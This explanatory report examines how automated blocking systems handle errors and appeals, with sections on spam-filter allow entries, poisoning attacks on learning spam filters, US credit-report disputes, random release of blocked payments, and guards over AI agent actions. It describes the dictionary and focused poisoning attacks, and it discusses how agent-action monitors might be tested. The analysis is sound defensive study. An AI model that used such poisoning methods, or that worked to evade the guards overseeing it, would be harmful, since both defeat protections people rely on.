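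The exemption thus expires only after the filter has learned to classify the mail correctly. This is better than a permanent exemption, which would let mail through if a criminal took over the supplier's account a year later. In the forum thread *'system has learned from the submission / mail is automatically allowed'* (underQualifried, 2025), a Microsoft employee explains that an expired allow entry had become redundant because the filter no longer classed mail from that sender as malicious.

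That conclusion doesn't always follow, because the filter may have had no mail from the sender to check. A reader of SehrishKhan's post asked about a sender who writes on 1 August, when the filter still flags the message, and next writes on 1 October. The allow would end on 15 September, and the October message would go to junk or quarantine. Anyone who sends a quarterly invoice could have this problem every time. The administrator can't solve it with a permanent allow, because Microsoft doesn't offer one for ordinary senders.

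Microsoft could handle rare senders better by starting the 45-day count only after the filter had judged a new message from the sender clean. It could also run the original message through the current filter before removing the allow entry, and keep the entry if the filter repeated its mistake. Either method would test whether the error was gone instead of inferring that from a lack of new mail.

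#### Which entry takes priority

Blocks take precedence over allows. If an administrator blocks a whole domain, an allow for one trusted sender at that domain won't work until the block ends or the administrator narrows it. This is safer when two administrators disagree, but it means that a standing exemption can't fix a block that is too wide.

Microsoft also limits which of its verdicts a customer can overrule directly. An administrator can allow a web address that the filter has classified as spam or ordinary phishing. If the filter has classified an item as malware or high-confidence phishing, the administrator must first submit it to Microsoft. The submission can then both override the verdict for that customer and provide evidence for correcting the filter. The successful appeals to Meta over the Colombian cartoon did not provide such evidence.

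### Poisoned training mail

Anyone who can send mail to a learning filter can influence what it learns, and attackers can use this to make it block legitimate mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, a free filter that scores words much as Graham's did. The attacker sends messages containing a huge number of ordinary words. The user correctly marks them as spam, which raises the spam score of every word in them.

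Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam and 1,000 good messages, and the attacker adds 20 messages that each contain an entire dictionary. The attacker then controls about 1% of the training mail. For words that had never appeared in spam, the scores change as follows:

| Good messages that contain the word | Score before the attack | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 1,000 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 20 of 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
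| 200 of 1,000 | 0 | 0.09 |

Common words are little affected, but rarer ones now count as strong evidence of spam. These include the names and technical terms that used to identify a user's legitimate mail, as "Lisp" did for Graham. Nelson and colleagues, who published the attack in 2008, found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless. Users would have to search their spam folders for ordinary mail or turn the filter off.

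Checking the labels wouldn't reveal the attack, because the messages really are spam. LiSA's noise test covered only reports with the wrong answer. Once somebody identifies the 20 messages, though, subtracting them repairs the filter completely.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which aims to block a particular message. If a company expects a bid from the attacker's competitor, the attacker can guess some of the words in the bid and send the company spam that contains them. The filter may then block the bid while letting the company's other mail through.

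#### Testing an update before accepting it

One defence, called "reject on negative impact" (RONI), measures how a message would affect the filter before the filter learns from it. RONI trains one copy of the filter with the new message and one without, then tests both on mail whose correct labels are known. If the message makes the filter noticeably worse, the filter doesn't learn from it. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), RONI blocked the dictionary-attack messages completely.

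Focused attacks remain difficult to stop because their damage shows up only in one future message, which the test mail doesn't contain. RONI can also fail to catch honest mistakes that build up slowly. A single misfiled invoice barely changes any score, so a filter that tests one message at a time could accept all 19 in the earlier example. Testing the combined effect of a week's updates would be more likely to reveal the problem, if the test mail includes some invoices.

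Another defence adjusts the cut-off between spam and good mail after each update. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both good mail and spam, so a higher cut-off may still separate them. This reduces the damage, but the filter keeps what it learned from the attack.

Keeping new training mail separate from old also helps. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) distinguishes a filter that retrains on a new batch from one whose first training set already contains attack messages. The second case is harder because nobody knows which messages to suspect. The paper's defence, which worked in both cases, models spam as a mixture of several types so that attack messages can form their own type.

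Wrong labels on real messages are harder to detect than strange messages. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* notes that defences based on spotting outliers can struggle with flipped labels, because the examples look much like genuine mail. The fake mailboxes that Falk describes produce such examples by reporting ordinary spam as legitimate. A provider that records which account made each report can instead wait until it discovers that an account is fake, then withdraw everything the filter learned from it, much as a blocklist operator removes every entry from a faulty detector.

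## Credit records and the right to dispute them

The operator of a mail blocklist can largely decide how long entries last and how to handle removal requests. US credit agencies also provide records that other companies use to turn people away, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act, first passed in 1970, sets many of their rules. It requires that people be told when a record has counted against them, sets deadlines for reviewing disputed records, and limits how long most negative records count.

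### Who supplies, stores and uses a credit record

Three national agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on about 200 million people. Roughly 30,000 suppliers, such as banks and debt collectors, voluntarily send the agencies records, according to the *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. A file lists a person's loans and cards, debts in collection, public records such as bankruptcies, and the companies that have asked to see it. Lenders buy the file, often with a score that summarises it.

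Insurers, telephone companies and some employers also use these records. If an agency sends an employer damaging public records, such as arrests or tax liens, the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* requires the agency either to tell the applicant at the time or to follow strict procedures for keeping the records complete and up to date.

Each lender decides how to respond to a recorded default, so the default isn't a block in itself. But many lenders consult the same files, and one wrong entry can lead to refusals from companies that have never dealt with the person.

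Some mistakes start with the supplier, which may report a paid debt as unpaid. In others, the supplier correctly reports a default but the agency puts it in the wrong person's file. Social Security numbers should prevent this because each person's is unique, but they are often missing or mistyped. The agencies therefore accept a record whose number doesn't match if enough other details do. As with image matching, this looser matching finds more of the right records but also more wrong ones.

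The U.S. Code requires credit reporting agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". An agency can follow such procedures and still have errors in its records, so people need a separate way to get them corrected.

### Challenging one wrong default

Suppose a lender refuses Ruth Keller a car loan because her file shows a default on a store card. The card belonged to another Ruth Keller, who lives in a different state and did stop paying.

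#### Notice of the refusal

Section 615 of the Act requires the lender to tell Ruth that it refused her because of a credit report. Under the U.S. Code, the lender must give her the credit score it used, name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that the agency "did not make the decision to take the adverse action". It must also tell her that she can dispute the record and has 60 days to get a free copy of it, where she can find the store card.

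If the lender had instead offered her a loan on much worse terms because of the record, it would normally have had to tell her that too. An AI company that passes a user's requests to a weaker model without telling the user has no comparable duty under this Act.

The U.S. Code requires a bank that reports negative information about a customer to notify that customer within 30 days. The store card's bank would have notified the other Ruth Keller, who was its customer, so Ruth would not have heard about the default this way. A notice sent when a record is created can't reach someone the record describes by mistake, so the notice given at the time of refusal is essential.

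#### Reinvestigation

Ruth tells the agency that the card isn't hers. Section 611, which is the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, then requires the agency to "conduct a reasonable reinvestigation" free of charge. The main deadlines are:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Agency tells the supplier about the dispute | 5 business days after receiving it |
| Agency finishes the reinvestigation | 30 days after receiving the dispute |
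| The same, if Ruth sends more relevant information in that time | Up to 45 days |
| Supplier finishes its own investigation | Same deadline as the agency |
| Agency sends Ruth the result and, as part of it, a revised report | 5 business days after finishing |
| Agency describes how it checked the record, if she asks | 15 days after her request |

The agency must consider all the relevant information Ruth submits and pass it on to the supplier. It can stop investigating early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is "frivolous or irrelevant", for instance because she sent too little information. It then has five business days to give her its reasons and list what it needs. Requiring this explanation is a good rule for any appeal system, because it lets a person with a valid case fix a weak application.

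If the agency deletes the entry within three business days and tells Ruth promptly, it can skip several of the other steps, including sending the dispute to the supplier. This gives it some reason to fix obvious mistakes quickly.

If the agency decides the record is correct, Ruth can add a short statement to her file, and later reports must show that she disputes the entry. This may help if a person reads the report. It is less useful if the lender relies on a score, because scoring models treat disputed information differently and scoring companies keep the details secret.

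If the agency deletes the entry, Ruth can ask it to notify anyone she names who received the old report in the past six months, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment. This comes close to a full correction because it reaches people who may still be relying on the mistake, but she has to know who they are and ask. The correction also doesn't oblige the car lender to reconsider, so she will probably have to apply again.

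#### When nobody can confirm the record

A credit reporting agency must delete or modify an item that is "inaccurate or incomplete or cannot be verified". The last condition puts the burden of proof on those who keep the record. If a store has closed and nobody has kept its card accounts, the agency must delete a customer's default on one of those accounts, even if the record of it was true.

This seems fair because Ruth can hardly prove that she never had a card, whereas a supplier should be able to show that she did. The Act goes further when a veteran sends proof that the government is responsible for a medical debt. The agency then has to delete the information without weighing the supplier's view.

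Deletion can remove more than the person wanted. The FTC gives the example of someone who disputes only the balance on an account. If the credit reporting agency can't confirm that the account exists, it removes the whole account instead of correcting the balance.

People can also abuse the rule by disputing a real default in the hope that the supplier won't answer in time. A guard that deleted every challenged block it couldn't verify would have the same problem, so such a rule suits only blocks whose removal could do little harm.

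#### Keeping a deleted record out

A deleted error can easily return, because suppliers report regularly and the next batch may contain it. The U.S. Code therefore bars an agency from restoring a deleted item unless the supplier "certifies that the information is complete and accurate". An agency that restores an item has five business days to tell the person in writing, and must mention the right to add a statement. It must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing by accident.

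The FTC rechecked the credit reports of 202 people about a year after agencies had changed the reports, and found that a deleted negative item had returned for two of the people, or 1% (Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015)). Because the sample was small, the true rate could be as high as 3.5%, but returning errors were clearly uncommon. Meta, by contrast, kept removing the Colombian cartoon after successful appeals.

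Guards that rebuild rules from old reports, as LiSA does, need similar protection. If the system kept a list of deleted items and the reasons for deleting them, it could require new evidence before restoring any of them.

#### What the supplier has to do

Section 623 gives the supplier its own duties. Under the U.S. Code, a supplier may not report information that it "knows or has reasonable cause to believe" is inaccurate, though a consumer's word alone doesn't count as reasonable cause. If the supplier discovers a mistake, it must correct it with the agency and stop reporting the error.

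Once the agency forwards a dispute, the supplier must investigate and consider everything the agency sent. If it finds an error, it must report the result to every other nationwide agency that received the information. It must then correct the item, delete it or "permanently block the reporting of that item", as appropriate. One successful dispute can therefore correct several copies, which doesn't necessarily happen when an image hash spreads through a database that many platforms share.

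The bank that issued the store card may find nothing wrong, because another person called Ruth Keller did default and the bank reported it correctly. The agency made the mistake when it matched the record to Ruth's file, so the bank may have no error to report to the other agencies. If those agencies matched the record in the same way, Ruth will have to dispute it with each of them.

She can also complain directly to the bank, but she should dispute the record with the agency too, because the Act lets people sue a supplier for failing to investigate a dispute that an agency has forwarded. Only federal and state officials can enforce the supplier's general duty to report accurately and its duties in direct disputes.

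### When true records expire

Section 605 limits how long agencies can report bad news, even if it is true. The U.S. Code sets these periods:

| Record | How long agencies may report it | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|
| Debt in collection or written off by the lender | 7 years | 180 days after the missed payments began |
| Bankruptcy | 10 years | Usually the date of the court's order |
| Civil judgment | 7 years, or until the legal time limit runs out if that is later | Date the court entered it |
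| Paid tax lien | 7 years | Date of payment |
| Criminal conviction | No limit | Not applicable |
| Most other negative items | 7 years | Date of the item |

If the other Ruth Keller stopped paying on 1 March 2026, the seven years run from 28 August 2026 to 28 August 2033. Selling the debt to a collector in 2030 doesn't restart them, because the period depends on when the missed payments began. The supplier must give the agency that date within 90 days of reporting the debt, and a collector can meet this duty by repeating the date the original lender gave.

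Lewis and Sergeant advised operators of mail blocklists to consider the latest evidence when deciding how long to keep an entry. This advice is compatible with the approach used for credit records if only new conduct counts as new evidence. Another spam message shows that an address is still dangerous, but nothing new is learned about a borrower when a collector buys an old debt. Likewise, a guard should not extend a block merely because somebody copied it to another list or because the guard blocked the same harmless action again.

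The limits don't apply to reports for loans or life insurance policies of $150,000 or more, or for jobs that pay at least $75,000 a year. In these cases an agency may still report a 12-year-old bankruptcy, presumably because a mistake costs more when more money is at stake. But Congress last raised the amounts in 1996, and prices have roughly doubled since, so the exceptions now cover many ordinary mortgages and jobs.

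These exceptions are possible because section 605 restricts what agencies may put in a report but doesn't require them to erase the underlying data. A guard could likewise stop applying an old block on a storage address to routine uploads but keep it available for when an agent tries to send customer records there.

Congress also cut the time limit for reporting bankruptcies from 14 years to 10 in 1978, and removed the seven-year limit for reporting convictions in 1998.

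Weaker evidence can expire much sooner. Some agencies prepare investigative reports, which draw on interviews about a person's character and reputation. Under the U.S. Code, an agency can't reuse negative information from such a report, other than public records, unless it verifies the information again or received it within the previous three months. This is a sensible model for blocks that rest on one uncertain judgment, because a block can continue only if somebody checks it again.

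People can sometimes have an accurate record removed before it expires. If a lender offers a rehabilitation programme for a private student loan, a borrower who makes the required series of payments on time can ask the lender to remove the default from the credit report. A borrower can do this only once per loan.

### How often records are wrong

Appeal figures from AI companies and platforms leave out everyone who didn't appeal. The FTC avoided much of this problem by inviting randomly selected people to check their credit reports. In its 2012 study, 1,001 people went through 2,968 reports with a trained helper and disputed anything that looked wrong and might affect their score. The company behind the FICO score then recalculated the scores.

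| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one item | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had every disputed item changed | 97 | 9.7% |
| Had a different score afterwards | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier for car loans | 52 | 5.2% |

If the last figure held for 200 million people, about 10 million could have been paying too much for a car loan or failing to get one. Most score changes were small. According to the FTC, about one person in 20 had a change of more than 25 points, and only one in 250 had a change of more than 100. A dispute could also lower a score, as happened with 16 of the 211 affected reports.

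The share of people with a real error is harder to determine. The FTC treated an item as a confirmed error if the credit reporting agency changed it after a dispute. This count probably includes some true items that nobody could verify, and it leaves out errors that the agency wrongly upheld. Having independent experts examine the original account records would have been more accurate but much more expensive.

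Only 3.9% of those invited took part, though they resembled the others in most respects that affect a credit score. The study also couldn't count errors in people's favour, such as a missing default, because participants had little reason to dispute them. In AI oversight, the equivalent errors are missed harms, which appeals will rarely reveal.

In a follow-up study published in 2015, the FTC interviewed 121 of the earlier participants whose disputes had left at least one item unchanged. Of these, 37 now accepted that the record was right, while 84 still believed that something was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to give up, some because they no longer thought the item mattered and others because they had no time. A company that treats the end of a dispute as agreement would count these people as satisfied.

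Of the 121 people interviewed, 49 said they had never received a notice of the result, and 29 of the 56 who recalled one said it gave no explanation, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog. Some may have thrown the letter away as junk mail. The blog also objects to the FTC calling these disputes "unresolved", because the word suggests that the credit reporting agency failed to finish its work when it may simply have disagreed with the consumer. The objection is fair, but the study can't show which side was right.

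### Reviews that only ask the supplier

The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, argued in *Automated Injustice* (2009) that the agencies did little to investigate disputes. They reduced a consumer's letter to a short code, sent the code to the supplier through a shared computer system and accepted whatever the supplier replied. The supplier often checked only that the disputed entry matched its own records. The FTC mentioned this criticism in its 2012 study but didn't test it.

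In Ruth's case, the bank might receive only the code for "not my account". A clerk there finds an account in the name of Ruth Keller with the details the bank reported and confirms the entry, so the agency keeps it. Ruth's letter may explain that the account belongs to another woman, who has a different birthday and has never lived in Ruth's state, but the code conveys none of this. The Act requires the agency to pass on all relevant information, so sending only the code would seem not to meet that requirement.

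In the industry's defence, agencies handle a huge number of disputes, and a shared format lets thousands of suppliers answer them within 30 days. Since 2013 the system has also been able to carry consumers' documents. In the FTC's study, 79% of those who filed a dispute had something changed, which would be unlikely if suppliers confirmed everything automatically. However, the participants had help finding errors, and most of them still had at least one disputed item left in place.

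CDIA, the credit reporting industry's trade association, emphasises the finding that "just" 5% of people had errors that could make them pay more. It also cites a 2011 study by the research group PERC, which found that 95% of people who disputed an item were satisfied with the outcome. CDIA calls the study independent, but the FTC describes it as produced for the industry. These findings mostly concern how often records are wrong or how people feel about the result, and they don't show that the agencies would catch a mistake like the one in Ruth's file.

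The underlying problem is that the supplier reviews its own report. There is a similar weakness in using one language model to assess a ban and then review the appeal with the same information. Ruth's case requires comparing her identity with the account holder's, which the agency can do better than the bank because the agency made the match. A good review would first identify which step could have caused the alleged mistake, then send the evidence to whoever can check that step.

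### The surge in complaints

People can also complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance. It forwards the complaint to the company and, if the person has already disputed the record with a national agency, that agency must check whether it met its legal duties. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows how fast complaints about all financial products have grown:

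| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

In 2025, 5.8 million of these (88%) were about credit or consumer reporting. Companies closed 40% of the credit reporting complaints they received with some relief other than money, such as a corrected record, and 51% with only an explanation. They gave an administrative response to most of the rest.

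One person can send complaints about several companies in a single session, and many people file more later, so the growth doesn't mean that records have become 19 times less accurate. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) also attributes the growth to credit repair firms, which charge to clean up people's files, and to social media personalities who give credit advice. It adds that language models and AI agents are making the problem harder to manage.

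Companies returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, and one national agency returned more than 90% of them. That agency may attract more fraud than its rivals or use a looser test for it. If it wrongly treats an honest person's complaint as fraud, that person loses the appeal before anyone has looked at the record.

About 90% of people who complained about errors or poor investigations at the three agencies said they had already disputed the record, but the true share is unclear. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier attempt in about 37% of its cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's rate was usually above 90%. Differences this large probably reflect how each company keeps or interprets its records. An agency that can't reliably tell whether it has reviewed an item before will struggle to notice that its first review failed.

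The agencies also gave some replies more than 1,000 times each in identical or nearly identical words. According to Mondaq, their software rejects batches of complaints that share common phrases. This can stop mass-produced disputes, but honest complaints written with ChatGPT may also have similar wording. A better test would compare the facts and documents in each complaint.

In June 2026 the CFPB announced changes to its complaint system, blaming abuse by credit repair firms and influencers (Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). By September, filing a complaint took more steps (Gerstner (2026), in *The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints*). Consumer groups particularly dislike the requirement that people contact the credit agencies first. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center called this an apparent "effort to stifle complaints" and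 said that the law creating the CFPB requires no such step, according to Americans for Financial Reform.

Asking people to go to the agency first gives the agency a chance to fix the mistake and starts the 30-day clock, but it delays help for people who have good reason to distrust the agency. In an October 2026 letter to Congress, *Urgent Need for Legislation to Address Credit Bureau Monopolies and Market Manipulation* (National Consumers League, 2026), consumer groups complained of disputes that trap people in "endless loops". Extra steps will also probably deter a busy person with one real error more than a firm that files thousands of complaints.

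The CFPB may also supervise fewer of the smaller credit reporting companies. In August 2025 it proposed raising the threshold for supervision, which was $7 million in annual receipts from credit reporting.

### What happens when true records disappear

Almost nobody benefits from a wrong credit record, but lenders may be able to use a true one to avoid losses. Economists have shown who gains and who loses when the law makes agencies stop reporting true records.

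David Musto's *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004) followed the credit files of Americans whose bankruptcies reached the ten-year limit. Once the bankruptcy was removed from their files, their scores jumped, and they obtained more credit cards with higher total limits. Those with better records to begin with gained the most. But over the following years, their scores fell and they defaulted more often than their scores before the removal would have predicted. The old bankruptcy therefore still helped predict risk after ten years. Lenders presumably took the losses or passed them on to other customers.

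Credit records can also harm people outside the credit market. In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (2018), Bos, Breza and Liberman studied a change in how long Swedish credit agencies kept records of missed payments. Until October 2003, the agencies removed a missed payment at the end of the third calendar year after it happened. From then on, they removed it exactly three years after it happened. The change shortened records by different amounts depending on when in the year people had missed the payment, so Bos and colleagues could compare similar people whose records lasted for different lengths of time.

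The study found that one extra year with a bad record reduced employment by about three percentage points and wages by about $1,000. The fall in credit was only about a quarter as large as the fall in earnings. More people also became self-employed, perhaps because employers had turned them away. The harm fell mainly on the more creditworthy of those who had missed payments, for whom the old record was presumably most misleading. In this case, limiting who could use the record might have helped as much as deleting it sooner.

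The Chilean government went much further in 2012, when it made credit agencies stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about 21% of the country's adults. Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and Zimmerman, in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2018), used bank records to estimate how the deletion changed each borrower's apparent risk, then compared the borrowing of people who looked safer afterwards with that of people who looked riskier.

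People who now looked safer, mostly those whose defaults had been deleted, borrowed 11.8% more, while people who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Many in the second group had never defaulted, but they were poor and had short credit histories, so banks could no longer easily distinguish them from people who had defaulted. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%, because the second group had borrowed much more to begin with. Under most of the assumptions Liberman and colleagues tried, the losses outweighed the gains.

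The studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Musto's study and the Swedish one mainly show how expiry affects people with a bad record, while the Chilean study also includes everyone who resembles them. A mass deletion is also a much bigger shock than a steady expiry rule, which lenders can plan for. Still, a similar problem could arise with a guard. If it loses its record of which storage addresses have received stolen data, it may treat every unfamiliar address as riskier and wrongly block more teams.

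## Payment fraud filters that release some blocked payments

The FTC could estimate how often credit records were wrong because the people they described could check them, but a payment company can't do the same for the payments it blocks. When it approves a payment made with a stolen card, the cardholder usually notices and disputes the charge, and the bank takes the money back from the shop (a chargeback). A blocked payment leaves no charge to dispute, so the company's records don't show whether the block was correct.

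False blocks can be about as common as fraud. The payment processor Stripe reports in *How we built it* that about 1 in 1,000 online payments is fraudulent and that its filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 false blocks, so half the filter's blocks would be mistakes even if it caught every fraud. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* gives a newer false-block rate of less than 0.05%. At that rate, one block in three could still be wrong. A company can calculate these rates only if it has some way to learn whether the payments it blocked were legitimate.

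### Selective labels

This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate with bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them. The known outcomes therefore come from defendants whom judges already considered fairly safe, and don't show how the others would have behaved.

Outcomes can be missing for most of the data a fraud filter learns from. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud filter for eBay on 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million blocked ones. The blocked payments, nearly two-thirds of the total, had no known outcome.

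A company that retrains its fraud filter has to decide how to treat the payments the old filter blocked. If it counts them all as fraud, the new filter copies the old one's false blocks. If it leaves them out, the data has no evidence that those blocks were false, and the new filter may also fail to learn the patterns that justified the correct blocks. Suppose the old filter blocks most payments in which the buyer's location doesn't match the card's country. The few it approves look safe in every other way, so hardly any are fraudulent. A new filter trained on them could treat a mismatch as harmless and let the fraud back in.

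Michael Manapat, who worked on fraud detection at Stripe, wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, that a new model becomes biased towards detecting whatever fraud the old one missed. Retraining can also make a filter more confident without making it more accurate. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one kind of case, and every case it accepts turns out well. Retraining then pushes its confidence to the highest value allowed, although the model has learned nothing about the cases it rejects.

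### Releasing a random share

Stripe's answer was to let a few suspicious payments through on purpose. In a later version of the talk, published in 2018, Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, explains the method:

1. The filter gives each payment a risk score and marks those above a limit, such as 50 out of 100, for blocking.
2. For each marked payment, the system draws a random number and releases the payment with a known probability, such as 5%.
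3. It records the score, the release probability, the original decision and what it actually did.
4. After about 60 days, when most disputes have arrived, it checks which released payments were fraudulent.
5. It gives each released payment a weight of one divided by its release probability, so that the payment also represents similar ones that stayed blocked.

The estimate of false blocks is then:

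false blocks ≈ sum of 1 / (release probability), over all released payments that proved legitimate

Suppose a filter marks 4,000 payments for blocking and the company releases 5% of them, or 200. Of those, 60 prove legitimate and 140 fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 marked ones, so about 1,200 of the 4,000 (30%) were legitimate. With 200 releases, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, or roughly 950 to 1,450 legitimate payments.

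The test also shows how much fraud the filter catches. The 140 frauds found among the released payments represent about 2,800 among all the payments the filter flagged. If disputes reveal another 700 frauds among the payments the filter approved, the filter caught about 2,800 of 3,500 frauds, or 80%.

The main cost is the fraud that the company lets through. A chargeback costs a US business an average of $128 in handling and fees, according to research by Mastercard and Javelin that Chargeflow cites. If the average payment is $100 and each fraud leads to a chargeback, the 140 frauds would cost about $32,000. Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately lets through $10,000 of fraud a month. That budget would cover about 63 releases a month, so the test would take just over three months.

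#### Releasing fewer of the riskiest payments

A company can reduce the cost by releasing more payments with scores near the limit, where the filter is least certain, and fewer with very high scores. In this version of the example, it again releases 200 payments:

| Score | Marked for blocking | Released | Weight of each | Legitimate among those released | Estimated false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
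| 50–80 | 2,000 | 160 (8%) | 12.5 | 72 | 900 |
| Over 80 | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 50 | 6 | 300 |
| Total | 4,000 | 200 | | 78 | 1,200 |

The company lets through 122 frauds instead of 140, but the margin of error is slightly wider. Without the weights, the company would estimate that 39% of the blocks were false (78 legitimate payments out of 200), when the right estimate is 30%.

Very low release rates make accuracy estimates unstable. If a company releases one in 10,000 of the payments with the highest scores, each released payment counts as 10,000 in the estimate. When Stripe first tracked its filter's accuracy over a moving 90-day period, the results jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period.

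#### Retries, retraining and old evidence

The calculation assumes that payments are independent, but a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. If each attempt has a 5% chance of release, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through. Manapat therefore recommends making a single decision to release or block all attempts in a checkout session.

The released payments can also train the next filter. In the first example, the company would give each approved payment a weight of 1 and each released payment a weight of 20, and leave out those that stayed blocked. It can use the same records to test any number of new filters or limits, such as blocking only above 62, without releasing more payments.

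By the time the disputes arrive, fraud may have changed. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that past outcomes can't guarantee anything about the current error rate unless the company assumes a limit on how fast that rate changes. Deng's method raises the upper estimate of the error rate as the evidence ages. Suppose a company permits automatic blocking only if at most 40% of the blocks are mistakes, and its test gives an upper estimate of 36%. If the company allows for one percentage point of change a month, the estimate is 38% after two months and blocking can continue. After five months it is 41%, so the payments go to human reviewers until the company has newer results.

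### Why a learner has to try what it distrusts

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this kind of problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992). They analysed a learner that finds out whether it was right only when it accepts an item, just as someone sorting apples might have to bite one to know if it is good. A learner that rejects every doubtful apple avoids the bad ones but never finds out which of its rejections were mistakes.

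Until recently, the known methods for nontrivial versions of this task relied on random choices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that a learner doesn't need them if one of the rules it is considering is perfect. The number of mistakes then grows at most slightly faster than the square root of the number of cases, so the share of mistakes falls over time. But the learner still has to accept some items it suspects. Random release also has two practical advantages. The operator knows each item's chance of release, which the weighting requires, and attackers can't predict which attempt will succeed.

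Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, found a related bias in people and organisations that repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't. They stop trying options that at first look worse than they are, and so become biased against them.

Suppose 1,000 new online shops all have a true fraud rate of 1%, and a filter judges each by its first 100 payments. By chance, about 18 shops will have four or more frauds. If the filter blocks those shops, it gets no more evidence about them and keeps treating them as at least four times riskier than they are. Other shops will look too safe at first, but they keep trading, so later payments correct the estimate. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias remains even if the learner only tries a disliked option less often. Releasing a small share of blocked payments therefore doesn't remove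 the bias by itself, and the company also needs to weight the results.

Slower learning also helps, but Denrell and March point out that it makes a learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad. LiSA's threshold for broad rules involves the same trade-off.

A company that learns only about the cases it flags has the reverse problem. Insurers typically investigate the claims that look most suspicious, so they never find out about fraud among the rest. In simulations in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025), this practice could leave the fraud model with wrong estimates however many claims the insurer investigated. Choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious ones, appeared to lead to correct estimates. Similarly, an operator who reviews only a guard's blocks would not find out about the harm the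 guard missed.

### Random release for AI agents

In *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), Wang, Qu and colleagues propose a similar remedy for a program that decides which of an AI agent's actions to run. If the program learns only from actions it allowed, it may never correct a score that is too low. Adding randomness among the allowed actions doesn't help, because actions that score below the limit still never run. They suggest running some of the rejected actions at a known rate and weighting the results as Stripe did.

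Their program is mainly meant to avoid wasted computing, so a bad release usually does little harm. A safety guard's mistakes can do much more. In the card example, each fraudulent payment released cost about $228. If one released command in 200 destroyed a database worth $1 million, a test of 200 releases would have an expected cost of $1 million.

Randomly releasing blocked actions suits those that do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as editing a file with a saved earlier version or installing a package in a temporary environment. It doesn't suit deleting a backup, sending customer data to an unknown address, or uploading confidential test results, since deleting the uploaded file later doesn't undo the leak. But if severe actions are never released, the test can't measure how often they are wrongly blocked, and weighting the results from other actions can't correct for this. For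 example, an error rate measured only on file edits can't be used to estimate the error rate for blocked uploads.

Most companies would also have too few blocks for such a test. In OpenAI's snapshot, the guard in Codex denied 7 of 10,000 actions. At that rate, a test with 4,000 blocks would need about 5.7 million actions. The guard's developer might reach that number by combining results from many customers, but each customer should agree first, because its files would be at risk.

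Random release provides even less evidence about a single entry on a list. If a blocked address attracts three uploads a month, a 5% release rate would test the entry about once every seven months. The operator would do better to run a safe test, such as uploading a harmless file, than to wait for a random release.

Agent actions also have no equivalent of a chargeback. Cardholders have a financial reason to check their statements, so 60 days without a dispute is decent evidence that a payment was legitimate. If an agent leaks a file, the victim may never find out, so somebody has to examine each released action, and the operator must decide in advance what counts as harm.

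### Substitutes for release

An operator can learn something about blocked actions without letting them happen:

| Method | What it can show | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the action in a sandbox | Direct effects, such as which files a command deletes | Effects outside the sandbox, or whether the user wanted the action |
| Human review of a random sample of blocks | The approximate share of false blocks and their common causes | Facts missing from the record |
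| Running a relaxed rule without enforcing it | Which blocks would end | Whether ending them would be safe |
| Checking what blocked people did later | Some clear false blocks | Mistakes affecting people who gave up |

A sandbox, here an isolated copy of the system, works best when all the possible damage would occur inside it. It can show that a cleanup command deletes only temporary files, but not who controls an outside storage address. A malicious program may also run harmlessly if it detects the sandbox.

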